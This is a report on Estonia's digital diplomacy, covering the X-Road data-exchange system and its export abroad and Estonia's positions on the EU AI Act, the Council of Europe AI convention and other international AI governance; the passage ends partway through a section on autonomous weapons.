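# Estonia's position on international AI governance and its digital diplomacy

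## The Estonian digital state and the export of X-Road

Estonia, a country of about 1.4 million people on the Baltic Sea, regained its independence from the Soviet Union in 1991 and joined the European Union and NATO in 2004. It is known internationally for its digital public services, and successive governments have used that reputation in foreign policy, first by helping other states build similar systems and more recently in negotiations on international rules for artificial intelligence (AI).

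Estonia's digital state is built on digital identity. Residents carry an identity card with a chip that lets them prove who they are online and sign documents with full legal force. Estonia now plans something similar for AI agents, called the AI ID code. The European Commission's *Digital Decade 2025 country reports* (2025) give Estonia's online services for citizens 96.1 points out of 100, against an EU average of 82.3. Outside government, Estonia's lead shrinks or disappears. Very fast fixed networks reach 76.3% of Estonian households, compared with 82.5% across the EU, and 13.9% of Estonian firms used AI in 2024, compared with 13.5% across the EU.

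Estonia is a parliamentary republic, and its official positions on AI come from the cabinet. The prime minister leads the cabinet and speaks for Estonia when EU heads of government meet. The Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, which took over digital policy from the economics ministry, drafts the positions on AI law. The Foreign Ministry's digital and cyber diplomacy department presents Estonia's views at the UN and other bodies outside the EU. On EU matters, parliament's European Union Affairs Committee gives an opinion on the government's position, and ministers must follow it or explain to the committee why they did not. The president represents the state abroad, but the office is largely ceremonial and a presidential speech does not bind the government. The Government Office of Estonia publishes a list of the cabinet's EU priorities, and the June 2025 version includes the aim of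 Estonia becoming the EU leader in developing and using AI.

### How X-Road handles one query

Estonia's tax board, health system and land registry each keep their own records, with no central database of residents' affairs. Since 2001 they have been connected by X-Road, open-source software through which separate databases exchange data directly and securely. For example, an official at the Social Insurance Board who needs to confirm a benefit claimant's address can use X-Road to get it from the population register, which a different authority runs. The Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS), the body in Tallinn that maintains the code, describes how the software works in *X-Road Architecture* (2025).

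Both organisations must first become members. The operator of the national X-Road enters them in a registry on a central server, and a certification authority that the operator trusts issues them digital certificates that prove their identity. The population register then offers a service, such as "address by personal number", and gives the Board the right to call it. Membership alone doesn't give access to any service, because each data owner decides who may use which service.

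The official logs in to the Board's own information system, which verifies her identity. X-Road authenticates organisations and only carries her identity in the request. The request goes to the Board's security server, a standard gateway that a member installs or shares with others. The gateway signs the request with the Board's key, finds the register's gateway in its local copy of the member registry, and opens an encrypted connection in which both gateways present certificates. The register's gateway verifies the signature, confirms that the certificates are still valid, checks the Board's access right and passes the request to the register. The answer returns by the same route, signed with the key of the authority that runs the register.

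Both gateways log the signed messages. An outside service timestamps each gateway's new log entries in a batch, by default once a minute, according to NIIS's *How Is the Time-Stamping Service Used in X-Road*. If a dispute arises later, neither side can plausibly deny what it sent or when.

The claimant's address has now travelled from one agency to the other without passing through the central server, which holds the member list and security rules but no personal records. Every gateway keeps a copy of that list, so exchange can continue during a short failure of the central server. The system still has shared weak points. Gateways need recent confirmation that certificates have not been revoked, and exchange stops if the certification authority cannot provide it for longer than the operator's limit. Exchange also stops if timestamping fails for longer than a set limit, which is four hours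 by default. X-Road does not convert data either, so if the Board and the register write addresses in different formats, the Board receives a validly signed address in the wrong format.

Within Estonia, X-Road mostly carries data requests between government agencies. *X-Road Insights*, an analysis of the public logs from December 2025 to May 2026 by the Estonian IT company Nortal, counted 1,083 organisations. Calls between government bodies made up 67.1% of the total, and the state supplied the data in about 90% of all calls. Private businesses, not counting public hospitals that are legally companies, accounted for roughly 4.6% of calls.

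### Who exports it, and why

Money is one motive for the export, but probably not the main one. Hardy (2024), in *Estonia's digital diplomacy*, argues that Estonia uses shared infrastructure to tie itself to its Nordic neighbours and to spread its own norms for digital government, with the threat from Russia a constant concern. A NIIS employee told him that the other Nordic countries see the cooperation largely as a matter of information systems, while Estonia sees it as a key part of its foreign and security policy. Hardy draws on only ten interviews, many with people whose organisations promote the technology, so the interviews are better evidence of what Estonians hope to achieve than of what they have achieved. Estonia has also worked with countries beyond the like-minded partners Hardy describes. It helped build a system similar to X-Road in Azerbaijan, which Freedom House, an American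 organisation that rates countries' political liberties, classes as "not free".

Several organisations are involved in the export. Estonia and Finland set up NIIS in 2017 to develop X-Road jointly, and Iceland became a full member under the three countries' *Adherence Agreement* (2021). NIIS now lists Ukraine, Québec, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, the Faroe Islands and Åland as associate members. X-Road's licence lets anyone use and alter the code for free. The e-Governance Academy, a non-profit in Tallinn, provides advice and training. Its *Digital Governance in Practice 2026* (2026) reports more than 380 projects since 2003. ESTDEV, the state's development agency, pays for some of this work in poorer countries. Estonia also co-founded GovStack with Germany, the UN's telecommunications agency and the Digital Impact Alliance. GovStack publishes specifications for reusable parts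 of a digital government so that states need not design each one from scratch.

Cybernetica, a private Estonian company, did much of the early work on X-Road and sells its own product descended from it, the Unified eXchange Platform (UXP). UXP can exchange data with X-Road but is proprietary. Promotional material tends to call both "X-Road", and customers have adopted the usage. On Ukraine's state portal, Diia, *System of Electronic Interaction of State Electronic Information Resources* describes the national exchange as based on X-Road, although the software is UXP.

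This is one reason to distrust totals of "X-Road countries". Another is that nobody keeps a complete register. NIIS invites operators to register their systems but cannot require them to, and the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *X-Road*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source software for public use, relies on what the owner reports. The Kyrgyz operator, Tunduk, mentions 20 other countries without naming them. Counting only places where a source identifies a working or installed system gives Finland, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Kyrgyzstan for X-Road itself, and Ukraine, Greenland, Benin and Namibia for UXP. There are surely others. Biometric Update's *South Africa trials govt data exchange platform modeled after Estonia’s X-Road* reported that South Africa's treasury has run a pilot on X-Road technology, but this count excludes pilots.

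Finland is Estonia's closest partner and the easiest case of X-Road's export. It opened its own X-Road platform in 2017 and later linked it to Estonia's, so that an organisation in one country can call a service in the other as if both belonged to a single system. In 2019 the two countries' tax boards and business registers agreed to exchange data this way. Finland adopted the exchange layer but not the rest of Estonia's model. A Finnish official told Hardy that replicating Estonia was not the goal, and Finland had already given up on electronic voting after poor trials.

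### Ukraine, Kyrgyzstan and Namibia

Ukraine is the largest adopter. At the Ukrainian government's request, the European Union funded a project from 2017 in which Cybernetica provided the platform and the e-Governance Academy managed the work. The resulting system, Trembita, went into full operation on 4 January 2020. *Trembita* (Burba and Rudenko, 2025), a presentation by two of the Academy's experts, reports 80 million transactions in 2020, 933 million in 2021, 825 million in 2022 (the year of Russia's full-scale invasion), 2.6 billion in 2023 and 5.3 billion in 2024. By April 2025, the system connected 283 organisations and 181 registers. Diia, the government's app and portal for citizens, received 64.7% of the data in the first quarter of 2025.

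These counts are credible, since a data exchange logs its own traffic, but the estimated benefits are less so. Burba and Rudenko credit Trembita with saving 1.3 billion hours. They assume that an average online service saves 7.3 hours and involves 73 transactions, which gives six minutes per transaction, and they apply that saving to all 13 billion transactions. They also assume that a visit to an office takes 1.83 hours, so each use of an online service would have to replace four visits. The top five recipients of data also included the finance ministry's verification platform and the conscription register, and it is hard to see how those exchanges saved anyone a visit. Cybernetica later claimed savings of €1.5 billion in corruption-related costs without showing how it derived the figure.

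Kyrgyzstan is more instructive because the same software first failed there and then succeeded. Estonia transferred X-Road in 2016, and the Kyrgyz named it Tunduk, after the opening at the top of a yurt. The government had also considered a foreign vendor's product, which was affordable but had closed source code and unusual cryptography, and advisers feared back doors. The e-Governance Academy trained at least 260 officials, developers and lawyers. *The Tunduk Story*, a case study by Gordon LaForge and Akash Kapur that NIIS republished, reports that two years later hardly any agency was using the system.

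The mandate changed in 2018, when the prime minister moved Nuria Kutnaeva from the anticorruption division of the Security Council to a new state enterprise that answered to his office, and her team obtained an order requiring every public body to connect. She started with about ten people, who worked the first six months without pay. Their first success was a link between the procurement portal and the tax service, which eliminated one paper certificate. They demonstrated it to ministries in hundreds of presentations. The hardest agencies to persuade were those that already had a proprietary system and a contract with its vendor. In 2020 the pandemic closed government service counters and made the exchange indispensable for food aid.

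According to LaForge and Kapur, traffic rose from 363,000 transactions in 2018 to 3.5 billion in 2024. The later figures are hard to reconcile. The digital ministry reported 2.4 billion for 2025, according to mts.kg, and the counters on the operator's website, Tunduk, showed 5.4 billion in November 2026. If that is a running total, it is too low for both annual figures to be right. The sources probably count different things, but traffic grew several thousandfold by any of their definitions.

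A high volume of exchanges also doesn't guarantee good services. Meder Toitonov, a consultant who has worked with the Kyrgyz government on its data systems, and Felix Shapiro argue in *Why integration alone cannot create a digital government* that the exchange works as designed but services still disappoint. Agencies define addresses, status codes and identifiers differently, so staff reconcile records by hand and ask citizens to send the same information again. The account draws on a practitioner's experience and gives no figures, but it describes a problem that X-Road's design leaves unsolved.

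The system has had few visible results in Namibia after twelve years. Cybernetica and the e-Governance Academy introduced Nam-X, a UXP platform, in 2014. Cybernetica lists later work including ESTDEV-funded advice and training in 2021–22, a German-funded project on statistical data in 2021, more ESTDEV-funded training in 2023, and another ESTDEV project, begun in 2024, to develop two services. Despite all this capacity building, the platform has no published traffic figures. The European Free Trade Association's review of Namibia's statistics agency, EFTA (2025), recorded that in August 2022 government bodies were not exchanging statistical data securely, and the reviewers hoped that a "new" cross-government platform would help.

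Cybernetica quotes a Namibian deputy minister who says that Nam-X has "revolutionised" the country's e-government. In a November 2025 opinion piece in The Namibian, *Namibia's Digital Ambitions*, however, the digital strategist Job Angula asked whether the system was operational at all, and complained that the prime minister's office, the ICT ministry and each line ministry's IT department had overlapping mandates. UNDP's *Namibia's Digital Identity Journey* describes the country as still deploying the platform. In August 2026 the home affairs minister launched a national infrastructure for digital certificates and warned ministries against building "isolated technology islands" (The Brief, *Govt moves to integrate digital services across ministries*, 2026), which Nam-X was meant to prevent.

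### What the software relies on

*Prerequisites for the adoption of the X-Road Interoperability and data exchange framework* (Saputro, Pappel and colleagues, 2020) gives the conditions for adoption as a suitable legal framework, political leadership, technical expertise, enough money and a secure digital identity. Estonia met them in circumstances that other countries cannot reproduce. After 1991 it built a state more or less from scratch, with few old systems to defend and some freedom to proceed by trial and error. Hardy cites research that traces Estonians' trust in their institutions to the memory of occupation. Iceland is rich and well connected and comfortably meets the formal conditions, but innovation there is still slow because its administration has little tolerance for mistakes.

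Trust also matters for a technical reason. X-Road's signatures and logs prove which organisation requested a record, but someone must still punish officials who request records improperly. A country can install the gateways in months and still lack the data protection authority or courts needed to act on what the logs show. After comparing several national systems, the Digital Impact Alliance (2024) concluded that no single approach suits every country and that long-term success depends on citizens' trust.

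Some critics go further and question Estonia's success at home. The public administration scholar Wolfgang Drechsler, whom Hardy quotes, calls the story that Estonia promotes abroad a "fairy tale". He argues in part that digital services cost money to run, which offsets some of the savings that Estonian officials advertise, such as the 2% of GDP that they attribute to digital signatures. This argument disputes the size of the savings but does not dispute that X-Road works.

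X-Road's exporters acknowledge that adoption depends on more than the software. NIIS's *What barriers typically arise when implementing X-Road?* describes the central installation as quite straightforward and says the difficulty lies in getting members to take part. Agencies that need data will not join until services are available, while agencies that hold data see no reason to offer services until there is demand. Each member covers its own costs of joining, but most of the savings go to the state as a whole. The first connection through X-Road also takes more work than an ordinary direct link between two systems, and only later connections are easier. NIIS recommends starting with something popular, such as the population register. Cybernetica's *Interoperability and seamless digital governance through Whole-of-Government* likewise says that technology alone is not enough, and GovStack's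 *National level* ranks a digital culture among officials and users above the software.

Both sides agree that the software can be transferred and that the other conditions for a digital state have to come from elsewhere. They disagree about whether those conditions must come first. Kyrgyzstan gives some support to the exporters' view that they need not. The system there came into heavy use even though the country adopted a comprehensive digital code only in July 2025, nine years after the transfer, offered the general public an app and a free electronic signature only after 2020, and still has registers that do not match. The only condition whose arrival coincided with the rapid growth in use was an office backed by the prime minister's authority. In Ukraine, the equivalent push came from a popular app that needed the data. These three cases cannot settle the question, because they had different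 donors and one involved a war. But Namibia had the platform, the training and repeated Estonian grants, and more than a decade later Angula could still ask who was steering the country's digital transformation.

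## Estonia in the negotiations on the EU AI Act

The AI Act binds Estonia's own ministries and companies, unlike X-Road, which other countries adopt by choice while Estonia advises them from outside. Estonia was also only one of 27 governments that had to agree on the Act's text with each other and with the European Parliament.

The Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and allows high-risk systems under strict conditions. High-risk systems include safety components in products such as medical devices, and systems for listed uses such as hiring, school admissions, welfare benefits, policing and the courts. Their developers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. A lighter tier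 carries only transparency duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. Most other systems face almost no new duties. General-purpose AI models have separate rules because nobody can list all their uses in advance.

### What Estonia asked for in 2021

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and member states commented on it article by article that autumn. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper dated 18 November, collects the comments of 17 governments. Estonia mostly wanted a narrower law than the Commission's draft, but wanted a stricter one on several points.

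The draft defined AI as software built with any technique on an annexed list, which ranged from machine learning to ordinary statistics. Estonia objected that this covered every data analytics tool and much that people would call IT. It wanted a definition limited to the more complex kinds of machine learning. It also doubted that the Commission should be able to change the list on its own, because the EU treaties let lawmakers delegate only "non-essential" matters and this list determined the law's scope. Estonia had the same worry about the list of high-risk uses, and asked for an impact assessment before any addition.

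A year before the release of ChatGPT, Estonia and Spain disagreed about how the law should treat general-purpose systems. Estonia's comments would have made the law stricter by making developers responsible for more. The draft based its assessment of a system on its "intended purpose", as described by its developer. Estonia pointed out that GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, already had many potential purposes, and suggested "foreseeable use" instead. It argued that a product should not cause harm in any reasonably foreseeable use, whatever its original purpose. Spain proposed exempting general-purpose systems from the rules on foreseeable misuse, since their developers could not anticipate what every customer would do.

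Estonia wanted the ban on subliminal manipulation to apply whenever a provider meant to distort someone's behaviour and harm was likely, even if the provider had not intended any harm. Sweden proposed adding "intentionally" to a neighbouring ban on exploiting vulnerable people, partly so that it would not cover social media.

Estonia was much less strict about the state's use of AI for security. It asked for a full exemption for national security, including AI used by intelligence agencies, and preferred a separate law for the police. The draft banned the police, with a few exceptions, from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as live face recognition on street cameras. Estonia wanted to widen the exceptions so that police could search for a missing child before they had any evidence of a crime, or for a missing person with mental health problems. The draft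 also allowed searches for suspects, but only for offences on a list taken from the European arrest warrant. Estonia complained that this list included counterfeiting means of payment and left out crimes against the state. It also feared that the police would need a new authorisation for each camera that picked up the same person. But it wanted the preamble to acknowledge that remote biometric identification seriously interferes with private life.

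Estonia's comments on high-risk uses were also mixed. It asked why police tools for detecting deepfakes were on the high-risk list, and wanted to make sure that the entry on crime analytics did not cover simple crime statistics. But it thought the exemption for "administrative tasks" in the courts was too broad, because software that assigns judges or decides which cases get priority can affect the outcome. It also questioned the technical documentation requirements line by line, asking, for instance, how the developer of open-source software could describe every form in which others put it on the market.

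The table compares Estonia's main requests with the 2024 Act. The public version of the working paper omits parts of other governments' comments, so the middle column may be incomplete.

| Estonia's request in 2021 | Other states with a similar request | The Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt national security | Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, France, Latvia, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden | Yes |
| Narrow the definition of AI | Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Netherlands, Slovakia, Sweden | Partly. The list of techniques is gone, but some logic-based systems still count |
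| Stop the Commission from changing the law's scope alone | Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Finland, Poland | Partly. It can still amend the list of high-risk uses, within limits |
| Replace "intended purpose" with "foreseeable use" | Slovakia had related doubts | No, but general-purpose models have their own rules |
| Ban harmful manipulation even without intent to harm | Slovakia wanted to drop the harm condition altogether | Yes |
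| Write a separate law for police AI | Czechia doubted the case for one law across all sectors | No |
| Let police use real-time identification to find missing people | Spain, for vulnerable groups | Yes |
| Reconsider listing deepfake detection by police as high-risk | Belgium | Yes, the final list omits it |

A match in the last column does not prove that Estonia had any influence, because a list of written comments cannot show whose arguments prevailed. Eight other governments asked for the national security exemption, so it would probably be in the Act even if Estonia had said nothing. Estonia's request for a separate police law was more distinctive, but it failed. Estonia most likely influenced the wording on manipulation, if it influenced anything, since few governments raised the point and the final text covers practices that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those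 that aim to. However, the European Parliament favoured similar wording.

### The 40% figure

In late 2023, as the negotiations neared their end, Estonia supported a risk-based law but disputed how the draft classified risks. *AI Unleashed or Tamed?* (Jater, 2024), a brief for the International Centre for Defence and Security in Tallinn, describes the government's objections. Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, told parliament on 3 November 2023 that 40% of the government's ongoing AI projects would count as high-risk. He questioned whether they all belonged in that category, complained that there was no proper impact assessment, and said the Act concentrated on regulating Europe's AI industry instead of supporting it.

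The 40% figure is good evidence that the Act would create work for the Estonian state, but weaker evidence for the government's broader claim that poor risk categories would hurt start-ups. Government projects are especially likely to involve benefits, policing or the courts, so we can infer little about private companies from the figure. Velsberg was also speaking a month before negotiators agreed on the final text. That text exempts systems in the listed areas that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task, but not systems that profile people.

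In 2023, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE interviewed nine start-ups and smaller firms, including Veriff, an identity verification company founded in Estonia. According to Jater, these firms generally welcomed a single set of rules for the whole EU market, but they too found the risk categories confusing and overly broad.

Risto Uuk, an Estonian researcher at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, agreed with part of Velsberg's criticism. He told Jater that the classification was methodologically weak and relied too much on political judgement. He also thought it treated general-purpose models too lightly, given that their effects are harder to predict. In his view, small companies that make specialised systems would bear a disproportionate share of the burden, although the developers of general-purpose models are far richer. But he opposed classifying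 risks entirely from concrete cases, because society should not wait for an AI system to do harm before deciding that it is dangerous.

Uuk's reply is a good answer to the demand that regulators leave a technology alone until someone has proved it harmful, which is close to how Jater describes the mood in Estonia. It is a weaker answer to Velsberg's request for an impact assessment, because such an assessment estimates likely harms and costs in advance and doesn't require anyone to wait for an accident. Uuk and Velsberg could agree on a better assessment and still disagree about what to do when its results are uncertain.

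Estonian officials also continued to oppose a ban on real-time biometric identification by the police. Jater treats this as part of Estonia's view that EU law should not cover national security, but the Act excludes national security entirely and still subjects the police to the ban and its exceptions. Even where an exception applies, police can use the technology only if their country has passed a law permitting it.

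### The Digital Omnibus

Once the Act was in force, Estonia put more emphasis on getting people to use AI. In May 2025 the Foreign Ministry commented on the Commission's planned Apply AI Strategy, a programme to speed up adoption. In its letter, *Seisukoha kujundamine Euroopa Komisjoni algatuse kohta* (Välisministeerium, 2025), the ministry supported the strategy and saw no pressing need for new legislation at that stage. It considered the strategy's non-binding status an advantage because each state could adapt the measures to its own priorities.

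In the EU priorities that the Government Office updated in June 2025, the Estonian cabinet asks for affordable access to EU supercomputers for small firms and raises the possibility of an Estonian branch of an AI factory, one of the EU's centres for AI development. It wants developers to train AI on enough text in small languages such as Estonian, with protection for copyright. It also calls for clear rules on who owns what AI produces and for an EU licensing market for training data, so that authors whose work is used in AI models do not lose out.

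On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI and a second package to amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and other digital laws. Estonia's cabinet adopted its response to both on 12 February 2026. Riigikantselei's *Eesti seisukohad EL digivaldkonna lihtsustamise koondpaketi kohta (Omnibus VII)* (2026), a letter from the Government Office to parliament, sets out the positions.

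The most urgent question was when the rules for high-risk systems would start to apply. Most were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready. The Commission proposed that the rules apply only after it had confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, but no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products. Estonia supported a delay but wanted fixed dates, so that everyone would know when the duties began. It also wanted companies and public bodies to have enough time to adapt after the standards appeared. These requests could conflict, because if the standards were late again, a fixed date could arrive before anyone had had time to apply them.

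The Commission wanted its AI Office to supervise many systems built on general-purpose models, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Estonia agreed, but only for cross-border and systemic risks that a member state could not handle alone. In its view, the AI Office should not duplicate or interfere with national supervision. Estonia would likewise support the proposed EU-level regulatory sandbox if it added something to national sandboxes, for example by testing systems that operate across borders.

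Two of the proposals would reduce the burden on companies. Estonia supported extending the Act's concessions for small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger ones, known as small mid-caps. It also supported requiring authorities that protect fundamental rights to work with market regulators, provided those authorities kept their power to investigate. Companies would then not have to submit the same documents twice.

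Estonia was more cautious about sensitive data. A developer checking whether a hiring tool treats ethnic groups differently may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR normally protects. The Commission proposed making it easier to use such data to find and correct bias. Estonia would accept this if developers protected people's privacy and justified the need for the data in each case. The new clause could not by itself serve as a legal basis for processing the data, so a developer would still need another one.

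The Commission also proposed relaxing the duty on companies to make sure that their staff understand the AI they use. The Commission and the member states would encourage training instead. Estonia replied that AI providers, the organisations that use AI and the public sector had to work together to develop these skills.

Estonia resisted some of the loosening of data protection law. It opposed a special clause on AI in the GDPR because it wanted the regulation to remain neutral between technologies, but it still wanted the general rules to give AI developers room. In the same letter, Riigikantselei argues that developers should be able to rely on any of the GDPR's existing legal grounds, that "research" should include AI development, and that public bodies also need to be able to train AI.

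The Commission wanted to limit people's right to see their own data to requests made for data protection purposes, which could affect, for instance, an employee who asks for records to use in a dispute with an employer. Estonia said the right should apply whatever the person's reason. It also wanted people subject to significant automated decisions to keep the right to contact a human and challenge the result. And it opposed transferring powers to the Commission from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators.

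As in 2021, Estonia asked the Commission for thorough impact assessments and was wary of giving it more power. It was more willing to give a role to eu-LISA, the EU's agency for large IT systems, which has its headquarters in Tallinn. Estonia proposed that a new EU portal for reporting cyber incidents run on the agency's infrastructure there.

### The final compromise

On 4 June 2026, five days before EU telecommunications ministers met, the cabinet decided to support the final agreement on the AI amendments. Riigikantselei's *Eesti seisukohad Euroopa Liidu transpordi, telekommunikatsiooni ja energeetika nõukogu (telekommunikatsiooniministrite)* (2026) states that Estonia could accept the compromise as a whole but would have preferred to keep the EU's Machinery Regulation, which sets safety rules for industrial machines, entirely within the scope of the AI Act. Estonia feared that separate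 rules for each sector would fragment the law and endanger common European standards.

On machinery, Estonia wanted the AI Act to cover more than it does after the compromise. This fits its other requests, because a small exporter usually finds one set of rules easier to follow than several. Estonia's support for the package means that the government found the outcome on dates, supervision and sensitive data at least acceptable, but not that it got everything it had asked for in February.

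Where the result did match Estonia's wishes, this does not prove Estonian influence, as with 2021, because other governments also wanted a delay with fixed dates. Estonia has about 0.3% of the EU's population, and a law like this normally needs the support of 15 of the 27 states, representing 65% of the population. Estonia therefore has to work with others, including through the D9+, an informal group of digitally advanced EU states that also includes the Nordic members, Ireland and the Benelux countries. The group coordinates positions on digital policy but has no vote in the Council. A shared position carries more weight than Estonia's alone, but it makes Estonia's contribution harder to identify.

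## Estonia and AI at the Council of Europe, the OECD and the UN

Estonia had its own vote on the AI Act, but it has not signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, because the EU joined on behalf of all 27 EU members. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the EU, with 46 member states including Estonia. According to the Council, all 46 took part in the drafting, as did the United States, Canada, Japan and several Latin American countries.

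### What the Framework Convention requires

Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to assess claims and refuses someone a benefit. The treaty text published by the Council of Europe (2024) requires the claimant's government to have measures to ensure that the office documents the system and its use, and that the claimant can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to a competent authority. The government must also have a procedure for finding and reducing the system's risks to human rights for as long as the system is in use, and an independent body to oversee compliance. If the government considers some use of AI incompatible with human rights or democracy, it must assess whether to ban or suspend that use.

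Governments have wide freedom in how they do this. The Convention requires them to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws may be enough, and it qualifies many duties with phrases such as "as appropriate". Each party must report on its measures within two years of joining. A Conference of the Parties can then make recommendations, but the treaty creates no court to enforce them.

The convention's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party declares whether it will apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU declared it would apply the principles through the AI Act. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticised the lack of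 clarity about private companies, given their large part in developing and deploying AI. This criticism matters less in the EU, where the AI Act already binds companies, than in a country with no such law.

Parties need not apply the Convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence at all. The security clause presumes that such activities still respect international law and democratic institutions, but a party doesn't have to report on whether they do. Opinio Juris calls the clause a "blanket exemption", which is a little too strong given that presumption. Estonia had asked for a full national security exemption from the AI Act in 2021, so this part of the Convention suited it.

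### How the EU joined for Estonia

Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, signed the Convention for the EU when it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (European External Action Service, *The European Commission signs historic Council of Europe Framework Convention*, 2024). The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, and EU ministers approved the Convention on 21 April. Kaja Kallas, a former Estonian prime minister, signed the ministers' decision as president of the Council, a role she holds as the EU's foreign policy chief, and not on behalf of Estonia. The EU ratified the Convention on 15 May and became its first party.

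The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) explains that the member states did not join the Convention separately because it overlaps so heavily with the AI Act that joining it could affect common EU rules. The EU therefore has the exclusive power to conclude it, and "only the Union should become a party". Agreements that the EU concludes still bind its members, so Estonia will have to comply once the Convention is in force.

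Estonia will implement the Convention only through the AI Act and other EU legislation, as the same decision provides. The Convention therefore adds little to what Estonian ministries and companies already have to do. Estonia supported the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules, and that delay also postpones part of the law through which the EU intends to fulfil the Convention.

Estonia gives up some influence by joining through the EU. In the Conference of the Parties, the Commission will speak and vote for the EU, and each member state may send one representative as part of the EU delegation. Estonia can influence the EU's position mainly beforehand, in talks among the 27 governments in Brussels. It has less to worry about on national security, because under the decision, the Commission may not take any position on the subject.

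The EU will ask for 27 votes in the Conference, one for each member state. If it cannot get them, the Commission should propose that the member states join alongside the EU, which means Estonia could still become a party in its own right.

The Convention is not yet in force. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) counted 21 signatures in September 2026, including the EU's. In October the Dutch government's treaty database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) listed no EU member state among the signatories and only one ratification, by the EU. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Because EU member states are staying out, those three must come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside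 the EU, 15 of which have signed. The Convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it cannot do so before 2027.

### Principles without legal force

The Convention defines an AI system, in short, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The wording comes almost unchanged from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that Estonia joined in 2010. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024, partly to deal with generative AI. The principles call for AI that respects human rights, works safely and is open to scrutiny, and for governments to invest in research and prepare workers for change. Estonia and the other members adhere to them.

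The Principles are not legally binding. Their most concrete effect on Estonia has probably come through their definition of an AI system. The AI Act uses a close variant of that definition instead of the list of techniques that Estonia criticised in 2021.

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It isn't binding either, but members must report on how they have carried it out. Estonia's report, prepared by the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, describes modest efforts to promote it: an Estonian translation, a workshop for schools in UNESCO's network, and general awareness-raising about AI ethics. Estonia had attended UNESCO's AI ethics forum but had used neither of its two assessment tools, although the ministry was interested in the one that measures a country's readiness for AI. Estonia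 expected to implement the Recommendation largely through the AI Act's governance structure and national AI plans, under which it is to spend at least €85 million in 2024–2026.

The ministry answered "yes" to nearly every question about whether Estonia had a particular law or policy, but its explanations often support a weaker answer. When asked whether the government must inform people when AI profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services, the ministry cited the GDPR's limits on automated decisions and an Estonian law on administrative procedure that "indirectly presumes" such notice. For rules on buying AI, it pointed to ordinary procurement law and some guidelines.

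Some of the report's statistics also need careful reading. It states that more than 39,900 companies use "AI and data-driven solutions", but elsewhere defines these as companies with at least a third of their employees in data-related roles. Its other estimate, that about 15% of companies have implemented AI, is much closer to the European Commission's 13.9% for 2024. The report is partly an advertisement for the Estonian digital state, presenting X-Road as the backbone of national data sharing and quoting the government's aim of having the greenest digital government in the world.

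Estonia has been more prominent in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 governments that promotes human rights on the internet. It chaired the group in 2013–14 and again in 2025. In a 2020 joint statement on AI, the coalition expressed concern about states using AI, including facial recognition, for repression. A year later, in the AI Act negotiations, Estonia asked for wider exceptions for its own police to use live facial recognition. Whether the two positions are compatible depends heavily on how well courts and regulators can keep the police within the law.

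### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. In it, governments committed to creating an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for states and others. The Assembly established both in August 2025 without a vote, so there is no voting record to distinguish Estonia from other countries. EU members also negotiated the Compact largely as a bloc. Within the Estonian government, the Foreign Ministry is in charge of implementing the Compact, according to the report to UNESCO.

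Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and now funds work on the risks of advanced AI, was one of the 39 members of the UN secretary-general's High-level Advisory Body on AI. The body, which worked in 2023–2024, recommended both a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. Tallinn served in a personal capacity, so these recommendations are not evidence of Estonia's position.

### Autonomous weapons

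Estonia has argued in its own name, and in some detail, about autonomous weapons. States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms considered needlessly cruel or dangerous to civilians. Informal talks began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. PAX's *Convergence* (2019) recounts that the group affirmed in its 2018 principles that existing humanitarian law applies fully to such weapons and that humans must remain responsible for their use. States have disagreed since then about whether a new treaty is necessary.

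*Reining in Autonomous Weapons* (Idarand, 2023) places Estonia among the states that consider existing law sufficient and would accept non-binding measures to supplement it if necessary. Idarand counted 30 states that wanted a binding ban. He worked at the Estonian Foreign Ministry for many years but wrote the paper in his own name for a Tallinn think tank. He acknowledges that Estonia has a commercial interest, since many Estonian companies work on military robots, loitering munitions and drone swarms.

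Estonia and Finland submitted a joint working paper to the group in August 2018. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation, lists it as *Categorizing lethal autonomous weapons systems*. How to categorise these weapons was already a political question. China had announced that year that it would support a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them as systems that involve no human control at any point, learn by themselves and strike indiscriminately. Idarand points out that such a weapon would already be illegal, and that under this definition every other autonomous weapon would go unregulated.

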